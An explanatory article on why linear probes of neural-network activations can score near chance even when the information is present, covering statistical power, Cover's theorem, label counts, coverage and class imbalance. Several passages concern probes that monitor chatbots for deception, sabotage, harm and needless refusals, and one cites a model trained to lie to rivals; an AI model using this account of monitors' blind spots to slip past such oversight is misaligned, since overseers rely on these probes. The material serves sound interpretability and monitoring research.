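# Statistical power and training faults in probes of neural networks

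## What is a probe, and how can it fail when the information is there?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. In a language model, each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. The length of this list, d, is usually in the thousands, and is 3,584 for Gemma-2-9b, a language model from Google. Nobody can tell by looking at these numbers whether the network has detected that a sentence is in the past tense, or that an email is spam. The standard way to find out is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the answer from the activations alone. Researchers freeze the network (keep its weights fixed), collect its activations on examples whose answers they already know, and train the probe on them. If the probe does well on examples outside its training data, the activations carry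 information about the answer.

In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces probing to 2015 studies of word vectors. Belinkov writes that a probe's score depends on the network, the network's training data, the probe, and the data used to train and test the probe. The last two are separate from the network, but either can lower the score.

### A spam probe, step by step

Spam detection makes a convenient example. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, took messages from Enron-Spam, a public collection of spam and ordinary mail, ran them through Gemma-2-9b and recorded the activations after layer 20. An email has many tokens and therefore many activations, which they collapsed into a single vector h, for instance by averaging them or by keeping only the last token's. A linear probe turns h into a score, using one weight per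 dimension and a constant b:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

Logistic regression, the usual method for choosing the weights, converts the score into a probability of spam,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

and looks for the weights that make the average loss over the N training emails as small as possible:

J = (1/N) Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢsᵢ)), where yᵢ is +1 for spam and −1 for ordinary mail.

An email with a score of 2 gets a spam probability of 0.88. It adds 0.13 to the loss if it is spam and 2.13 if it is ordinary mail, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. A probe that gave every email a score of 0 would add log 2, about 0.69, for each one. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses the same loss for linear probes meant to detect sabotage and deception. Most researchers also add a ridge penalty, a term proportional to the squared size of the weights, which limits how closely the probe can fit chance patterns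 in a small training set.

Researchers usually split the examples into separate training, validation and test sets. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, followed this standard procedure on 113 yes-or-no datasets. They fitted each probe to up to 1,024 training examples, tried ten settings (for logistic regression, ten penalty strengths), kept the setting that did best on the validation examples, and then scored that probe on the test set. The training score is useless as evidence, because a probe with thousands of weights can often fit a few hundred labels perfectly whatever they mean. The best validation score is slightly inflated too, because luck helps decide which of the ten settings comes out on top. Tyagi and Heimersheim used no validation data in their main results, because they wanted to know what a probe could do with as few as one to ten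 spam emails, which left none for validation. They therefore used a fixed penalty, which may not suit the data.

The simplest test score is accuracy, the share of emails that the probe puts in the right class. Accuracy depends heavily on the mix of classes. If nine emails in ten are ordinary, a probe that labels every email ordinary is 90 percent accurate but has learned nothing. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem. It is the probability that the probe scores a random spam email above a random ordinary one. For example, if two spam emails score 1.4 and 0.2, and three ordinary ones score 0.9, −0.3 and −1.1, the spam email scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

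The chance level is the expected score when the activations are unrelated to the label. For AUC it is 0.5 regardless of the mix of classes, but for accuracy it is 0.5 only when the classes are the same size, as in Tyagi and Heimersheim's test set. A probe with an AUC far below 0.5 consistently ranks the emails in the wrong order, so it is not performing at chance.

### False negatives and power

Suppose the spam probe scores an AUC of 0.53. The experimenter tests the null hypothesis that the true value is 0.5, fails to reject it, and reports that there is no signal. If the activations did hold a signal, meaning information that a linear probe could have read given unlimited clean data, the report is a false negative. (The same phrase also describes a single spam email that a working probe lets through, which is a much smaller failure.)

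Power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a stated size when the effect exists, so the risk of a false negative is one minus the power. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) works out how much data it takes to tell two probes apart, using the usual minimum power of 0.8. It also charts the sizes of the datasets in common probing suites, which range from hundreds of examples to more than 100,000. Experiments of the same design can therefore differ greatly in power, and a result reported only as "near chance" does not show whether the experiment's power was high or low.

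Suppose a laboratory probes for many properties, half of which are readable, and accepts a false alarm rate of 5 percent. About 17 percent of its null results are false negatives if its power is 0.8, compared with 42 percent if its power is 0.3. At the lower power, a null result is only slightly better than a coin toss as evidence that a property isn't readable.

Researchers have often read too much into low probe accuracy. Belinkov collects examples from the early literature, including a 2018 statement by Hupkes and colleagues that "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". A high score on fresh test data is fairly good evidence that the information is present, because such a score is hard to get by accident, and this makes it easy to assume that a low score is equally good evidence of absence. More recent papers usually allow for one alternative. *Mechanistic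 Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) takes low accuracy to mean that the information is either missing or not linearly accessible, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes it to mean that the information is absent or the probe is not expressive enough. Both omit the possibility that the experiment was faulty or too small. *Excess Separability* (2026) is more careful and calls a negative result weak evidence of absence, showing only that no linear probe can decode the property at the chosen place in the network. This is still too strong, because the experiment directly shows only that *one* linear probe, fitted to one set of labels in one particular way, did not decode the property.

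### Where the missing score goes

The coarsest way to divide the blame has an exact formula. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, start from the probe's cross-entropy, which is the logistic loss above averaged over all possible examples and counted in bits:

cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL(p‖q)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activations, which is exactly 1 bit if half the emails are spam. I(T;R) is the mutual information, the number of bits by which the activations R reduce that uncertainty for an ideal reader. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities q are from the true probabilities p, and it is never negative. A spam probe with a cross-entropy of 1 bit does no better than a coin flip. The activations may hold no information, and the probe has correctly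 settled on 50 percent for every email. Or they may hold 0.8 bits, and the probe's own error is also 0.8 bits. Both cases give the same score, and Zhu and Rudzicz point out that the error term cannot be computed directly.

A probe can therefore only give a lower bound on the information in the activations, as Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) stress in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. If the label has 1 bit of entropy, a cross-entropy of 0.3 bits proves that the activations hold at least 0.7 bits of information about it. A cross-entropy of 1 bit gives a lower bound of zero, which is true of any activations.

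The probe's own error combines several faults with different remedies, so separating them is more useful. The table uses invented numbers to show how a spam probe's AUC falls from a perfect score to the 0.53 that the experimenter sees.

| Stage | AUC | Loss at this stage | What the loss concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect score | 1.00 | | |
| Best possible predictor of any kind | 0.98 | 0.02 | The network: information missing from the activations |
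| Best linear probe, unlimited clean data | 0.95 | 0.03 | The network and the kind of probe: information present but unreadable |
| Linear probe fitted fully to the actual training labels | 0.70 | 0.25 | The experiment: too few labels, or wrong ones |
| Probe that the training run really produced | 0.56 | 0.14 | The experiment: a bad penalty or an unfinished fit |
| Score on the actual test set | 0.53 | 0.03 | The experiment: luck in the test sample |

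The losses add up to 0.47, of which only 0.05 is due to the network. The first three losses can never be negative, but the fourth and the last can be. The fourth can be negative because a probe trained with a well-chosen penalty is often better than one that fits its training labels exactly.

Activations seldom lack the information entirely. Pimentel and colleagues note that BERT, an early language model, computes its activations from the sentence by a fixed rule and almost certainly never gives two sentences the same ones. Together, the activations therefore contain exactly as much information about, say, grammar as the sentence does. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this for the decoder-only transformers behind current chatbots. With probability one over the random starting weights, different prompts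 lead to different activations at the last token, and this remains true after training. They found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six models, and built an algorithm that recovers the exact text from the activations at a given layer. The proof assumes smooth components and does not cover deliberate rounding of the numbers. Still, if a label depends only on the text, the first loss should be close to zero once the network has processed all of the text. It can be large when a researcher takes the activation from a token before the words that reveal the label, or when the label depends on something outside the text, such as whether the sender later went to prison.

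Readability is therefore the more interesting question about the network. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the difference with intercepted messages in cipher. Someone with unlimited computation could extract the enemy's plans from the messages, but a reader who cannot break the cipher learns nothing from them. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family of permitted predictors, as the amount by which access to the data reduces the lowest loss that any member of the family can reach. For a probe, the family might be all linear classifiers. Usable information can *grow* as a network computes, because a later layer may put information into a form these predictors can use when an earlier layer did not.

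Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, is a real example. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the first researchers to probe it asked whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20 percent of squares wrong, while small nonlinear networks got only 1.7 to 4.6 percent wrong in the deeper layers, which suggested that the model stored the board in a nonlinear form. Other researchers then relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or empty, from the point of view of the player to move. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes reach about 75 percent accuracy at every layer with the old labels and up to 99.5 percent with the new ones. A disc is black if it is "mine" and the player to move is black, or if it is "yours" and the player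 to move is white, and no single weighted sum of "mine" and the player's colour can express that rule. More data would not have helped the linear black-and-white probe, which needed either different labels or to be replaced by a nonlinear probe.

The remaining losses come from the experiment, and there is good evidence that they can be the larger share. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang, 2023) divides the error of linear probes on 169 image networks into components. The largest component in the older networks was unreadable information, but in the best recent ones it is the loss from training the probe on a finite number of examples. One network, SwAV, supports 76 percent accuracy when the probe trains on all of ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, but only 37 percent when it trains on three pictures per class.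 Another network, MSN, supports 74 and 63 percent. Someone who compared the two using only three pictures per class would wrongly conclude that SwAV's activations contain far less information about the objects in the photographs. This loss depends partly on the network, since some activations need many more labels than others, but enough labels will remove it, whereas they cannot restore information that a network has discarded.

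Training labels can also mislead a probe when they fit two things equally well. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained Gemma-2-9b to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe for the true bit, fitted only on conversations with allies, scored an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. With allies, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so the probe's training labels could not separate them. The bit could still be read from the same activations, since probes fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. Jayabahu cautions that these probes also had about twice as many examples, and that they may simply be reading a copy of the bit, which the prompt states outright.

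Finally, the test itself adds noise. The smallest test sets that Kantamneni and colleagues used hold 100 examples. With 50 positive and 50 negative examples, a probe that has learned nothing will score between about 0.39 and 0.61 in 95 tests out of 100, and a probe with a modest real signal can easily score in the same range.

A high probe score shows that the information is readable, but not that the network uses it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image network that counts objects. They copied activations from one image's run into another's to see whether the count changed. In the final layers, probes could read the count from the activations at the objects' positions with over 90 percent accuracy, but replacing those activations did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly at the same positions, but replacing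 the activations flipped the answer.

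## How many labelled examples does a probe need?

A probe trained on too few labels often scores perfectly on its training set and near chance on new examples, because it has more parameters than the labels can determine. In Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, each activation has 4,096 dimensions, so a linear probe trained on a few hundred labels has 4,097 parameters to fit.

### What a perfect training score is worth

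Suppose a researcher labels n emails "spam" or "ordinary" by tossing a coin. A theorem gives how often a linear probe could still separate the two classes without error. It is usually called Cover's function-counting theorem, after a 1965 paper, but Cover had already given a new proof of it in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964), where he credits the older proofs to a method of the 19th-century geometer Ludwig Schläfli.

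The theorem concerns boundaries that pass through the origin. It assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that no d or fewer of them are linearly dependent. The number of labellings that such a boundary can separate is then

C(n, d) = 2 Σ B(n−1, k), summed over k = 0, 1, …, d−1

where B(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n−1.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one point at a time. Given a labelling of n points that some boundary separates, a new point can take either label if a separating boundary can pass exactly through it, because a tiny tilt then puts the point on either side. Otherwise only one label works. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one dimension of freedom, so C(n, d−1) of the labellings allow both labels. Hence C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1), and applying this rule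 repeatedly gives the formula.

The probe's constant b lets the boundary lie away from the origin and counts as one extra dimension. For four points at the corners of a square, the formula with d = 3 gives 14 separable labellings out of 16. In the other two, each class is a pair of diagonally opposite corners.

Dividing C(n, d) by the total number of labellings, 2ⁿ, gives exactly the probability of getting at most d−1 heads in n−1 tosses of a fair coin. At n = 2d there are 2d−1 tosses, and "at most d−1 heads" is just as likely as "at least d heads", so the probability is one half. For large n, Orhan's normal approximation is equivalent to Φ((2d − n)/√n), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With d = 4,096, a probe can always separate random labels on 4,096 emails or fewer, and it can do so 98 percent of the time on 8,000 emails, half the time on 8,192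 and 1 percent of the time on 8,400. A perfect training score on a few thousand examples is therefore no evidence that the activations have anything to do with the labels.

Cover also studied how often a separable training set determines the class of a new point. He called a new point ambiguous if two boundaries both separate the training set but put the point in different classes. For a probe with a constant term, the share of separable random labellings that leave a new point ambiguous is C(n, d)/C(n, d+1). In 4,096 dimensions, this share is about 98 percent with 8,192 training points and still about a third with 16,384.

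General position is a strong assumption. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) extended the count to data that lie on low-dimensional sets in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*. The threshold becomes twice the smallest number of dimensions that any component of the data spans, so activations confined to a 100-dimensional subspace would have a threshold of 200 instead of 8,192. Real activations are unlikely to be confined this way, and a little variance in every other direction restores the threshold of 8,192, because an unpenalized probe can put very large weights on those directions. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *RAPTOR* that labelled activations are often nearly linearly separable.

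This does not mean that a probe needs 2d labels. 37steps' *curse of dimensionality*, an essay from a pattern-recognition website, objects that Cover's argument treats all labellings as equally likely, which real labels never are. Spam emails, for example, resemble one another. Cover himself set aside the tendency of points in the same category to cluster, but an estimate of how many labels a probe needs has to account for it.

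### Two clouds of activations

In the simplest model, spam activations are centred on +μ and ordinary ones on −μ, where μ is a vector with d entries, and every dimension adds independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. If μ is known, a probe can classify each activation h by the sign of μ·h. For spam, μ·h has mean |μ|² and standard deviation |μ|, so the probe is right with probability Φ(|μ|). With |μ| = 1.5 that is 93 percent, and no amount of data can raise it.

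A real probe has to estimate μ. One way is to subtract the average ordinary activation from the average spam activation and halve the result, which is the idea behind Tyagi and Heimersheim's "mass-mean probe". With n/2 emails in each class, the estimate is w = μ + ε, where each entry of the error ε has variance 1/n. There are d entries, so the squared length of ε is about d/n. With 4,096 dimensions and 100 emails, that is about 41, while the squared length of μ is only 2.25, so the estimated direction is mostly error.

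Now let this probe score a new spam email. The error ε is nearly perpendicular to μ, so the average score is still about |μ|². The email's own noise, however, enters through the whole length of w, and gives the score a standard deviation of √(|μ|² + d/n). Therefore

accuracy ≈ Φ( |μ|² / √(|μ|² + d/n) )

The AUC is Φ(√2 × the same ratio) because it compares the scores of two emails, which doubles the average gap but increases its standard deviation only by a factor of √2.

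Training accuracy, by contrast, rises as labels become scarcer. Each training email contributed its own noise to w, which pushes that email's score by about d/n in the right direction, so the training accuracy is about Φ(√(|μ|² + d/n)). The table uses |μ| = 1.5 and d = 4,096, and its last column shows the training accuracy when μ = 0 and there is no signal to find.

| Labels n | Test accuracy | Test AUC | Training accuracy | Training accuracy with no signal |
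|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 56% | 0.59 | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.69 | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 81% | 0.90 | 99% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 92% | 0.97 | 95% | 74% |
| Unlimited | 93% | 0.98 | 93% | 50% |

With 20 labels, a probe reaches only 56 percent accuracy on a signal that supports 93 percent, and most experimenters would call that result chance. With 1,000 labels it reaches 81 percent, even though it has only a quarter as many labels as dimensions and could have separated the training examples under any labelling. Cover's threshold therefore helps with interpreting a training score but is a poor guide to how many labels to collect.

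Having few labels reduces accuracy much more when the signal is weak. When d/n is far larger than |μ|², the ratio inside Φ is close to |μ|²√(n/d), so n has to grow sixteenfold to keep the ratio steady when |μ| halves. With |μ| = 0.5, the ceiling is a modest but real 69 percent, and a probe trained on 1,000 labels reaches only 55 percent.

### Why real activations often need fewer labels

The table would be discouraging if real activations had 4,096 equally noisy dimensions. They usually vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in most others. The formula is easy to adapt. Let v be the noise variance along μ, and let Q be the sum of the *squared* variances over all d directions. Then

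accuracy ≈ Φ( |μ|² / √(v|μ|² + Q/n) )

In the round clouds, v = 1 and Q = d. Suppose instead that 100 directions, including the direction of μ, have variance 1 and the other 3,996 have variance 0.001. Q falls from 4,096 to about 100, since the low-variance directions add almost nothing to the error. With |μ| = 1.5, accuracy rises from 56 to 80 percent with 20 labels, and from 63 to 89 percent with 100 labels.

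Whether fewer effective dimensions mean fewer labels depends on what happens to the noise. The usual measure of effective dimension is the participation ratio, the square of the total variance divided by Q. If the same total variance of 4,096 were squeezed into 100 directions, each would have a variance of 41 and Q would rise to about 168,000, so a difference-of-means probe would need more labels than before. Some formulas in neuroscience also imply that fewer dimensions require more labels when the total variance is fixed. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, developed a theory of how a brain could learn a concept from one or a few examples. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* explains that the error in this theory depends on the distance between the centres of two clouds,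 their relative sizes, the number of directions in which each varies, and how those directions line up with one another and with the line between the centres. The number of directions and the number of examples appear as a product, so more of either reduces the error. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* derives an error formula with the same product. These results are consistent with the earlier 100-direction example because they hold the overall size of the clouds fixed, while that example holds the noise in each important direction fixed and removes it from the rest.

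*Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* applies the Sorscher theory mainly to LLaMA-3-8B and finds that the relevant geometry varies from layer to layer. A probe could therefore need more labels at some layers than at others.

A more direct check is to train the same probe on growing amounts of data. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) does this for probes that predict when a language model should call an external tool. Across six models, the AUC was between 0.81 and 0.89 with 90 labels and between 0.89 and 0.96 with 900. On Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.823, 0.885, 0.914, 0.920 and 0.927 with 90, 225, 450, 675 and 900 labels. The two-cloud formula gives 0.823, 0.883, 0.911, 0.922 and 0.927 with |μ| = 1.12 and 220 dimensions. With all 4,096 dimensions and a signal strong enough to give 0.823 from 90 labels, the formula would give 0.985 from 900.

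The agreement is striking, but fitting two adjustable numbers to five scores is a weak test, and the study used penalized logistic regression, not a difference of means. The figure of 220 is best taken as the number of equally noisy dimensions that would cause the same trouble, and it probably changes with the model and the label. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that larger models often need fewer spam examples, but with 90 labels, the tool-calling probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored only 0.826, compared with 0.894 for the one on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

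### Three concepts with very different needs

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) contains the most thorough measurements of how many examples a probe needs. Companies increasingly use probes to monitor chatbots, and they usually have another language model write the training data because real examples of dangerous conversations are scarce. Checkervarty studied three concepts that such a monitor might look for: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether the assistant's reply is harmful to a person, and whether the reply follows the user's instructions.

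Checkervarty trained probes on layer 32 of Gemma-3-27B-IT. Each probe applied a linear map to every token and took a weighted average of the results. Four language models wrote the training conversations, using either a general prompt that only defined the concept or a detailed prompt that also described the kinds of conversation in the evaluation sets. The training sets ranged from 10 to 590 conversations, with eight random draws at each size. The fourteen evaluation sets contained 6,462 conversations in total. Four of these sets were about high stakes, four about harm and six about instructions.

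Checkervarty also trained the same kind of probe on the evaluation distributions, using cross-validation. These probes reached an average AUC of about 0.98 on every concept. Probes could therefore detect all three concepts from the activations, and lower scores reflect the training data. The table gives average AUCs for two of the generators, GPT-OSS-120B in the last row and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the others.

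| Concept and prompt | 10 | 30 | 80 | 110 | 170 | 350 | 590 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes, detailed | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Harmful, detailed | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Instruction, detailed | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Instruction, general (GPT-OSS) | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

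To compare curves with different heights, Checkervarty fitted each with

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

where L is the floor, U the level that the curve approaches, and k its steepness. At n = m the fraction equals one half, so m is the number of examples that delivers half of the total gain, which Checkervarty calls the half-gain size. Its median was 22 for high-stakes, 22 for harmful and 164 for instruction following. (The two-cloud curve for the tool-calling probe on Llama-3.1-8B has a half-gain size of about 28.) The half-gain size depended mainly on the concept. Across four probed models, the concept and the evaluation set together explained 42 to 45 percent of its variance on a log scale, while the generator, the probed model and the prompt explained under 10 percent between them.

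The individual fits are rough. Each estimates four parameters from only six or seven sizes, and for a third of the curves that were not flat, the 95 percent interval for m spans more than a factor of ten. The medians also leave out 68 flat curves, including 49 instruction curves that stayed at chance. Leaving them out probably makes instruction following seem to need fewer examples than it does, although some of the flat curves may come from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a much smaller model on which probes did not learn the concept from any amount of this data.

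Instruction following might need so many more examples simply because it is a harder concept. Checkervarty tested this by sorting the training conversations into kinds, one for each evaluation set. The instruction kinds include needless refusals, answers that contradict a supplied document, and replies that answer an earlier question again. For each evaluation set, Checkervarty drew three learning curves, using only conversations of the matching kind, the whole mixture, or the mixture without the matching kind. Checkervarty also trained a probe on one kind and scored it on the others, then repeated the experiment with real conversations in place of generated ones. In each cell below, the first number is for generated data and the second is for real data.

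| Median | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size, matching kind only | 7 / 12 | 7 / 9 | 11 / 17 |
| Half-gain size, all kinds mixed | 8 / 16 | 18 / 20 | 117 / 75 |
| Share of the gain kept without the matching kind | 95% / 95% | 90% / 76% | 67% / 51% |
| AUC of a probe trained on one kind, scored on others | 0.98 / 0.87 | 0.86 / 0.75 | 0.80 / 0.59 |

Within a single kind of conversation, instruction following is barely harder to learn than the other concepts. The concepts differ more in how much training on one kind helps with another. A probe trained on tense doctor–patient dialogues can also recognize high stakes in a chatbot conversation, but training on needless refusals does little to help a probe detect replies that contradict a document. So in a mixture of six kinds of instruction-following data, only about one conversation in six is much use for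 any given evaluation set. Checkervarty attributes 79 percent of the gap in half-gain size on generated data, and 66 percent on real data, to this lack of coverage.

Instruction following has six evaluation sets and the other concepts have only four, so a mixture of its sets is bound to have fewer examples from each. But the four high-stakes kinds substitute for one another almost completely, even though they are also quite unlike each other. Their directions from negative to positive examples are about as close to perpendicular across kinds as they are for instructions.

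The real data are better evidence here than the generated data. On generated data, the matching-kind curves for instructions level off at an AUC of about 0.84, while the mixed curves approach 0.97, so 11 matching conversations achieve half of a smaller gain. On real data, both curves approach 1.00, so the comparison is fair, and 17 conversations of the matching kind are as useful as 75 mixed ones. But three concepts are a small sample, and coverage may matter less for others.

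Checkervarty derives a planning rule from this result. If a concept covers K kinds of conversation, and a probe trained on one kind scores an AUC of T on the others, then the mixture needs roughly 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T) times as many examples as a single kind to reach half the gain. For real instruction data, K = 6 and T = 0.59 give a factor of 5.1, or about 87 conversations, compared with a measured 75. The rule did worse on generated instruction data, where it predicted a factor of 3.0 and the measured median was 6.3. Because the rule only covers half the gain, an experimenter who wants to rule out a signal should plan for considerably more examples.

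### Ten examples, or 800?

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained probes on LLaMA2-7b-chat to tell correct statements and answers from incorrect ones. They found that training on 10 examples per dataset worked about as well as training on 800.

Much of the difference arises because Liu and colleagues counted examples per dataset. They pooled up to 41 training datasets, so 10 examples from each make about 400 in all, well above the largest median half-gain size that Checkervarty reports for any concept.

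The test was also unusual because Liu and colleagues used kinds of task that were missing from the training data, such as summarization and sentence completion. If a probe is limited by the range of tasks in its training data, another 790 examples of other tasks should add little compared with examples of the tested tasks. Their other experiments fit this explanation well. A logistic regression probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, scored 82 percent on that dataset and averaged 54 percent on eight others. Training on all 41 datasets raised the average on the same eight to 69 percent, and adding examples from the test datasets themselves raised it to 79 percent. Ten examples from each training dataset were therefore enough to learn what that dataset could contribute on the unseen tasks, but the activations contained more usable information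 than those probes had learned to extract.

### Reading a learning curve

A learning curve can often show whether a probe scores near chance because it had too few labels or because the signal is missing, which a single score cannot show. To produce the curve, the experimenter draws several random subsets of, say, 50, 100, 200 and 400 examples, trains a probe on each, and scores every probe on the same test set. Doubling the size at each step makes sense because the gains tend to shrink as the data grow. Several draws are needed at each size because scores vary with the examples drawn. Even with eight draws, Checkervarty's estimate of the gain between neighbouring sizes had a standard error of 0.005 to 0.01.

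If the curve is still rising at the largest training size, the final score is only a lower bound on what the probe can do. Checkervarty's instruction probes, trained on conversations that DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote from the detailed prompt, scored 0.65 with 30 examples, 0.72 with 80 and 0.93 with 590, and were still improving at 590. Someone who had stopped at 30 might have blamed the low score on the activations. Extrapolating such a curve is risky because a slow climb to a high level looks much like a faster climb to a lower one. Among Checkervarty's curves that were still rising at 590 examples, about half had half-gain sizes uncertain by more than a factor of ten.

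A curve that levels off above chance shows that there is a signal, but the height of the plateau depends on the training data as well as the network. Liu and colleagues got past a plateau at 69 percent by adding data of the right kind. Some plateaus come from the labels. On two of Checkervarty's evaluation sets, five different prompts all produced flat curves, and a language model that audited the labels rejected about a fifth of the contested examples in one set and a sixth in the other. Adding the wrong data can even lower the score. Instruction probes trained on conversations that Llama-3.3-70B wrote from the general prompt peaked at 0.78 with 80 examples and fell to 0.71 with 590.

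A curve that stays flat at chance is the hardest to interpret, because it can mean either that the signal is missing or that finding it takes more labels than anyone has collected. In the two-cloud model with 4,096 dimensions and |μ| = 0.5, accuracy is 50.5 percent with 10 labels, 50.9 percent with 30 and 51.6 percent with 100. The curve would look flat over this range on any ordinary test set, yet it eventually climbs to 69 percent. At first, the margin over chance grows with the square root of the number of labels, so quadrupling the labels only doubles the margin, and a margin of half a point remains too small to detect after the labels have doubled several times.

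Real probes behave the same way. The last row of the earlier table stays between 0.54 and 0.56 from 10 to 110 examples, which looks like a well-replicated null result, and then starts to rise. Checkervarty wrote a separate prompt for each evaluation set, including two sets in which the assistant drifts back to an earlier question or document. The probes for those two sets were at chance with 30 examples and still improving at 540, towards a fitted level of 0.97. Some curves stay flat however many examples are added, because the data are of the wrong kind. With general prompts, every curve for needless refusals on Gemma-3-27B-IT was flat, at levels between 0.53 and 0.72, although real examples of such refusals brought the probe to about 0.99.

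A flat curve therefore rules out only signals that would have been detectable by its last point. The two-cloud formula gives a rough estimate of how many labels that takes. For a signal with a ceiling of 69 percent accuracy, a probe needs about 5,700 labels to reach just 60 percent if all 4,096 dimensions are equally noisy, and about 300 if the noise is equivalent to 220 dimensions. An experimenter who stopped at 100 labels would probably have missed the signal in either case.

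## What do unequal classes and wrong labels do to a probe?

The two-cloud model assumes classes of equal size and correct labels, but real datasets often have neither. A company that monitors a chatbot for deception may have thousands of honest conversations and only five deceptive ones, and the hurried annotators or language model that labeled them may have made mistakes. Either fault can bring a probe's score closer to chance.

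### A real signal at 90 percent accuracy

If 10 percent of emails are spam, a probe that labels every email ordinary is 90 percent accurate. Even a probe that detects a real signal may barely beat this baseline. With a weak signal, |μ| = 0.5, a probe that uses the exact direction of μ has an AUC of 0.76. Because ordinary emails are nine times as common as spam, the probe maximises its accuracy by calling an email spam only when the evidence favours spam by more than nine to one. Logistic regression does this by lowering the constant b by log 9, or about 2.2. When the signal is this weak, few emails pass that threshold, so the probe catches only 4.5 percent of the spam and wrongly flags 0.35 percent of ordinary mail. Its accuracy is 90.1 percent, and a researcher who compared this with the 90 percent baseline would probably report that there was no signal.

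With the threshold moved to the midpoint between the clouds, the same probe classifies 69 percent of each class correctly. Its weights, its ranking of the emails and its AUC stay the same. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two classes' accuracies, removes the misleading baseline but still depends on the threshold. It is 52 percent at the first threshold and 69 percent at the second.

Overfitting can also put the threshold in the wrong place. In a difference-of-means probe, each training email's own noise shifts its score away from the other class, and the shift is larger in the smaller class. It is d/(2n₁) for each of n₁ spam emails and d/(2n₀) for each of n₀ ordinary ones. With 4,096 dimensions, 100 spam emails and 1,750 ordinary ones, the shifts are 20.5 and 1.2. If |μ| = 1.5, the training spam scores about 23 on average and the ordinary training mail about −3, so a threshold halfway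 between them is near 10. New spam doesn't get this shift, so it scores 2.25 on average, with a standard deviation of 3.6. Only about 2 percent of it clears the threshold, although the probe's AUC is 0.81.

Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, analysed the same two clouds for the classifier that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Unpenalized logistic regression converges to this classifier when the training set is linearly separable. In simulations with 100 examples in 200 dimensions, the error on the minority class approached 100 percent as that class shrank, while the error on the majority class approached zero. They found the same distortion of training scores in real activations, including BERT's activations for film reviews, where 2 percent of the training reviews were negative.

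Their theory for very high dimensions also shows when moving the threshold can rescue a probe. It comes down to comparing d/n₁ with the strength of the signal:

- If d/n₁ is far below |μ|², ordinary training classifies both classes well.
- If d/n₁ is far above |μ|² but far below |μ|⁴, ordinary training misses nearly the whole minority class, but a better threshold makes both error rates small.
- If d/n₁ is far above |μ|⁴, no threshold does better than guessing.

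In the middle range, a probe can rank examples almost perfectly and still detect hardly any positives.

### Class weights

The usual remedy is to give the rarer class more weight in the loss. At a 90/10 split, the "balanced" setting in the scikit-learn library makes each spam email count nine times as much as an ordinary one. This raises b by about log 9, or 2.2, so a probability of 0.5 now means the evidence is equally good for both classes. The probabilities then apply to a mailbox that is half spam. To get probabilities for the actual mailbox, one has to subtract 2.2 from the score before converting it to a probability. The weights add no information about the direction of μ.

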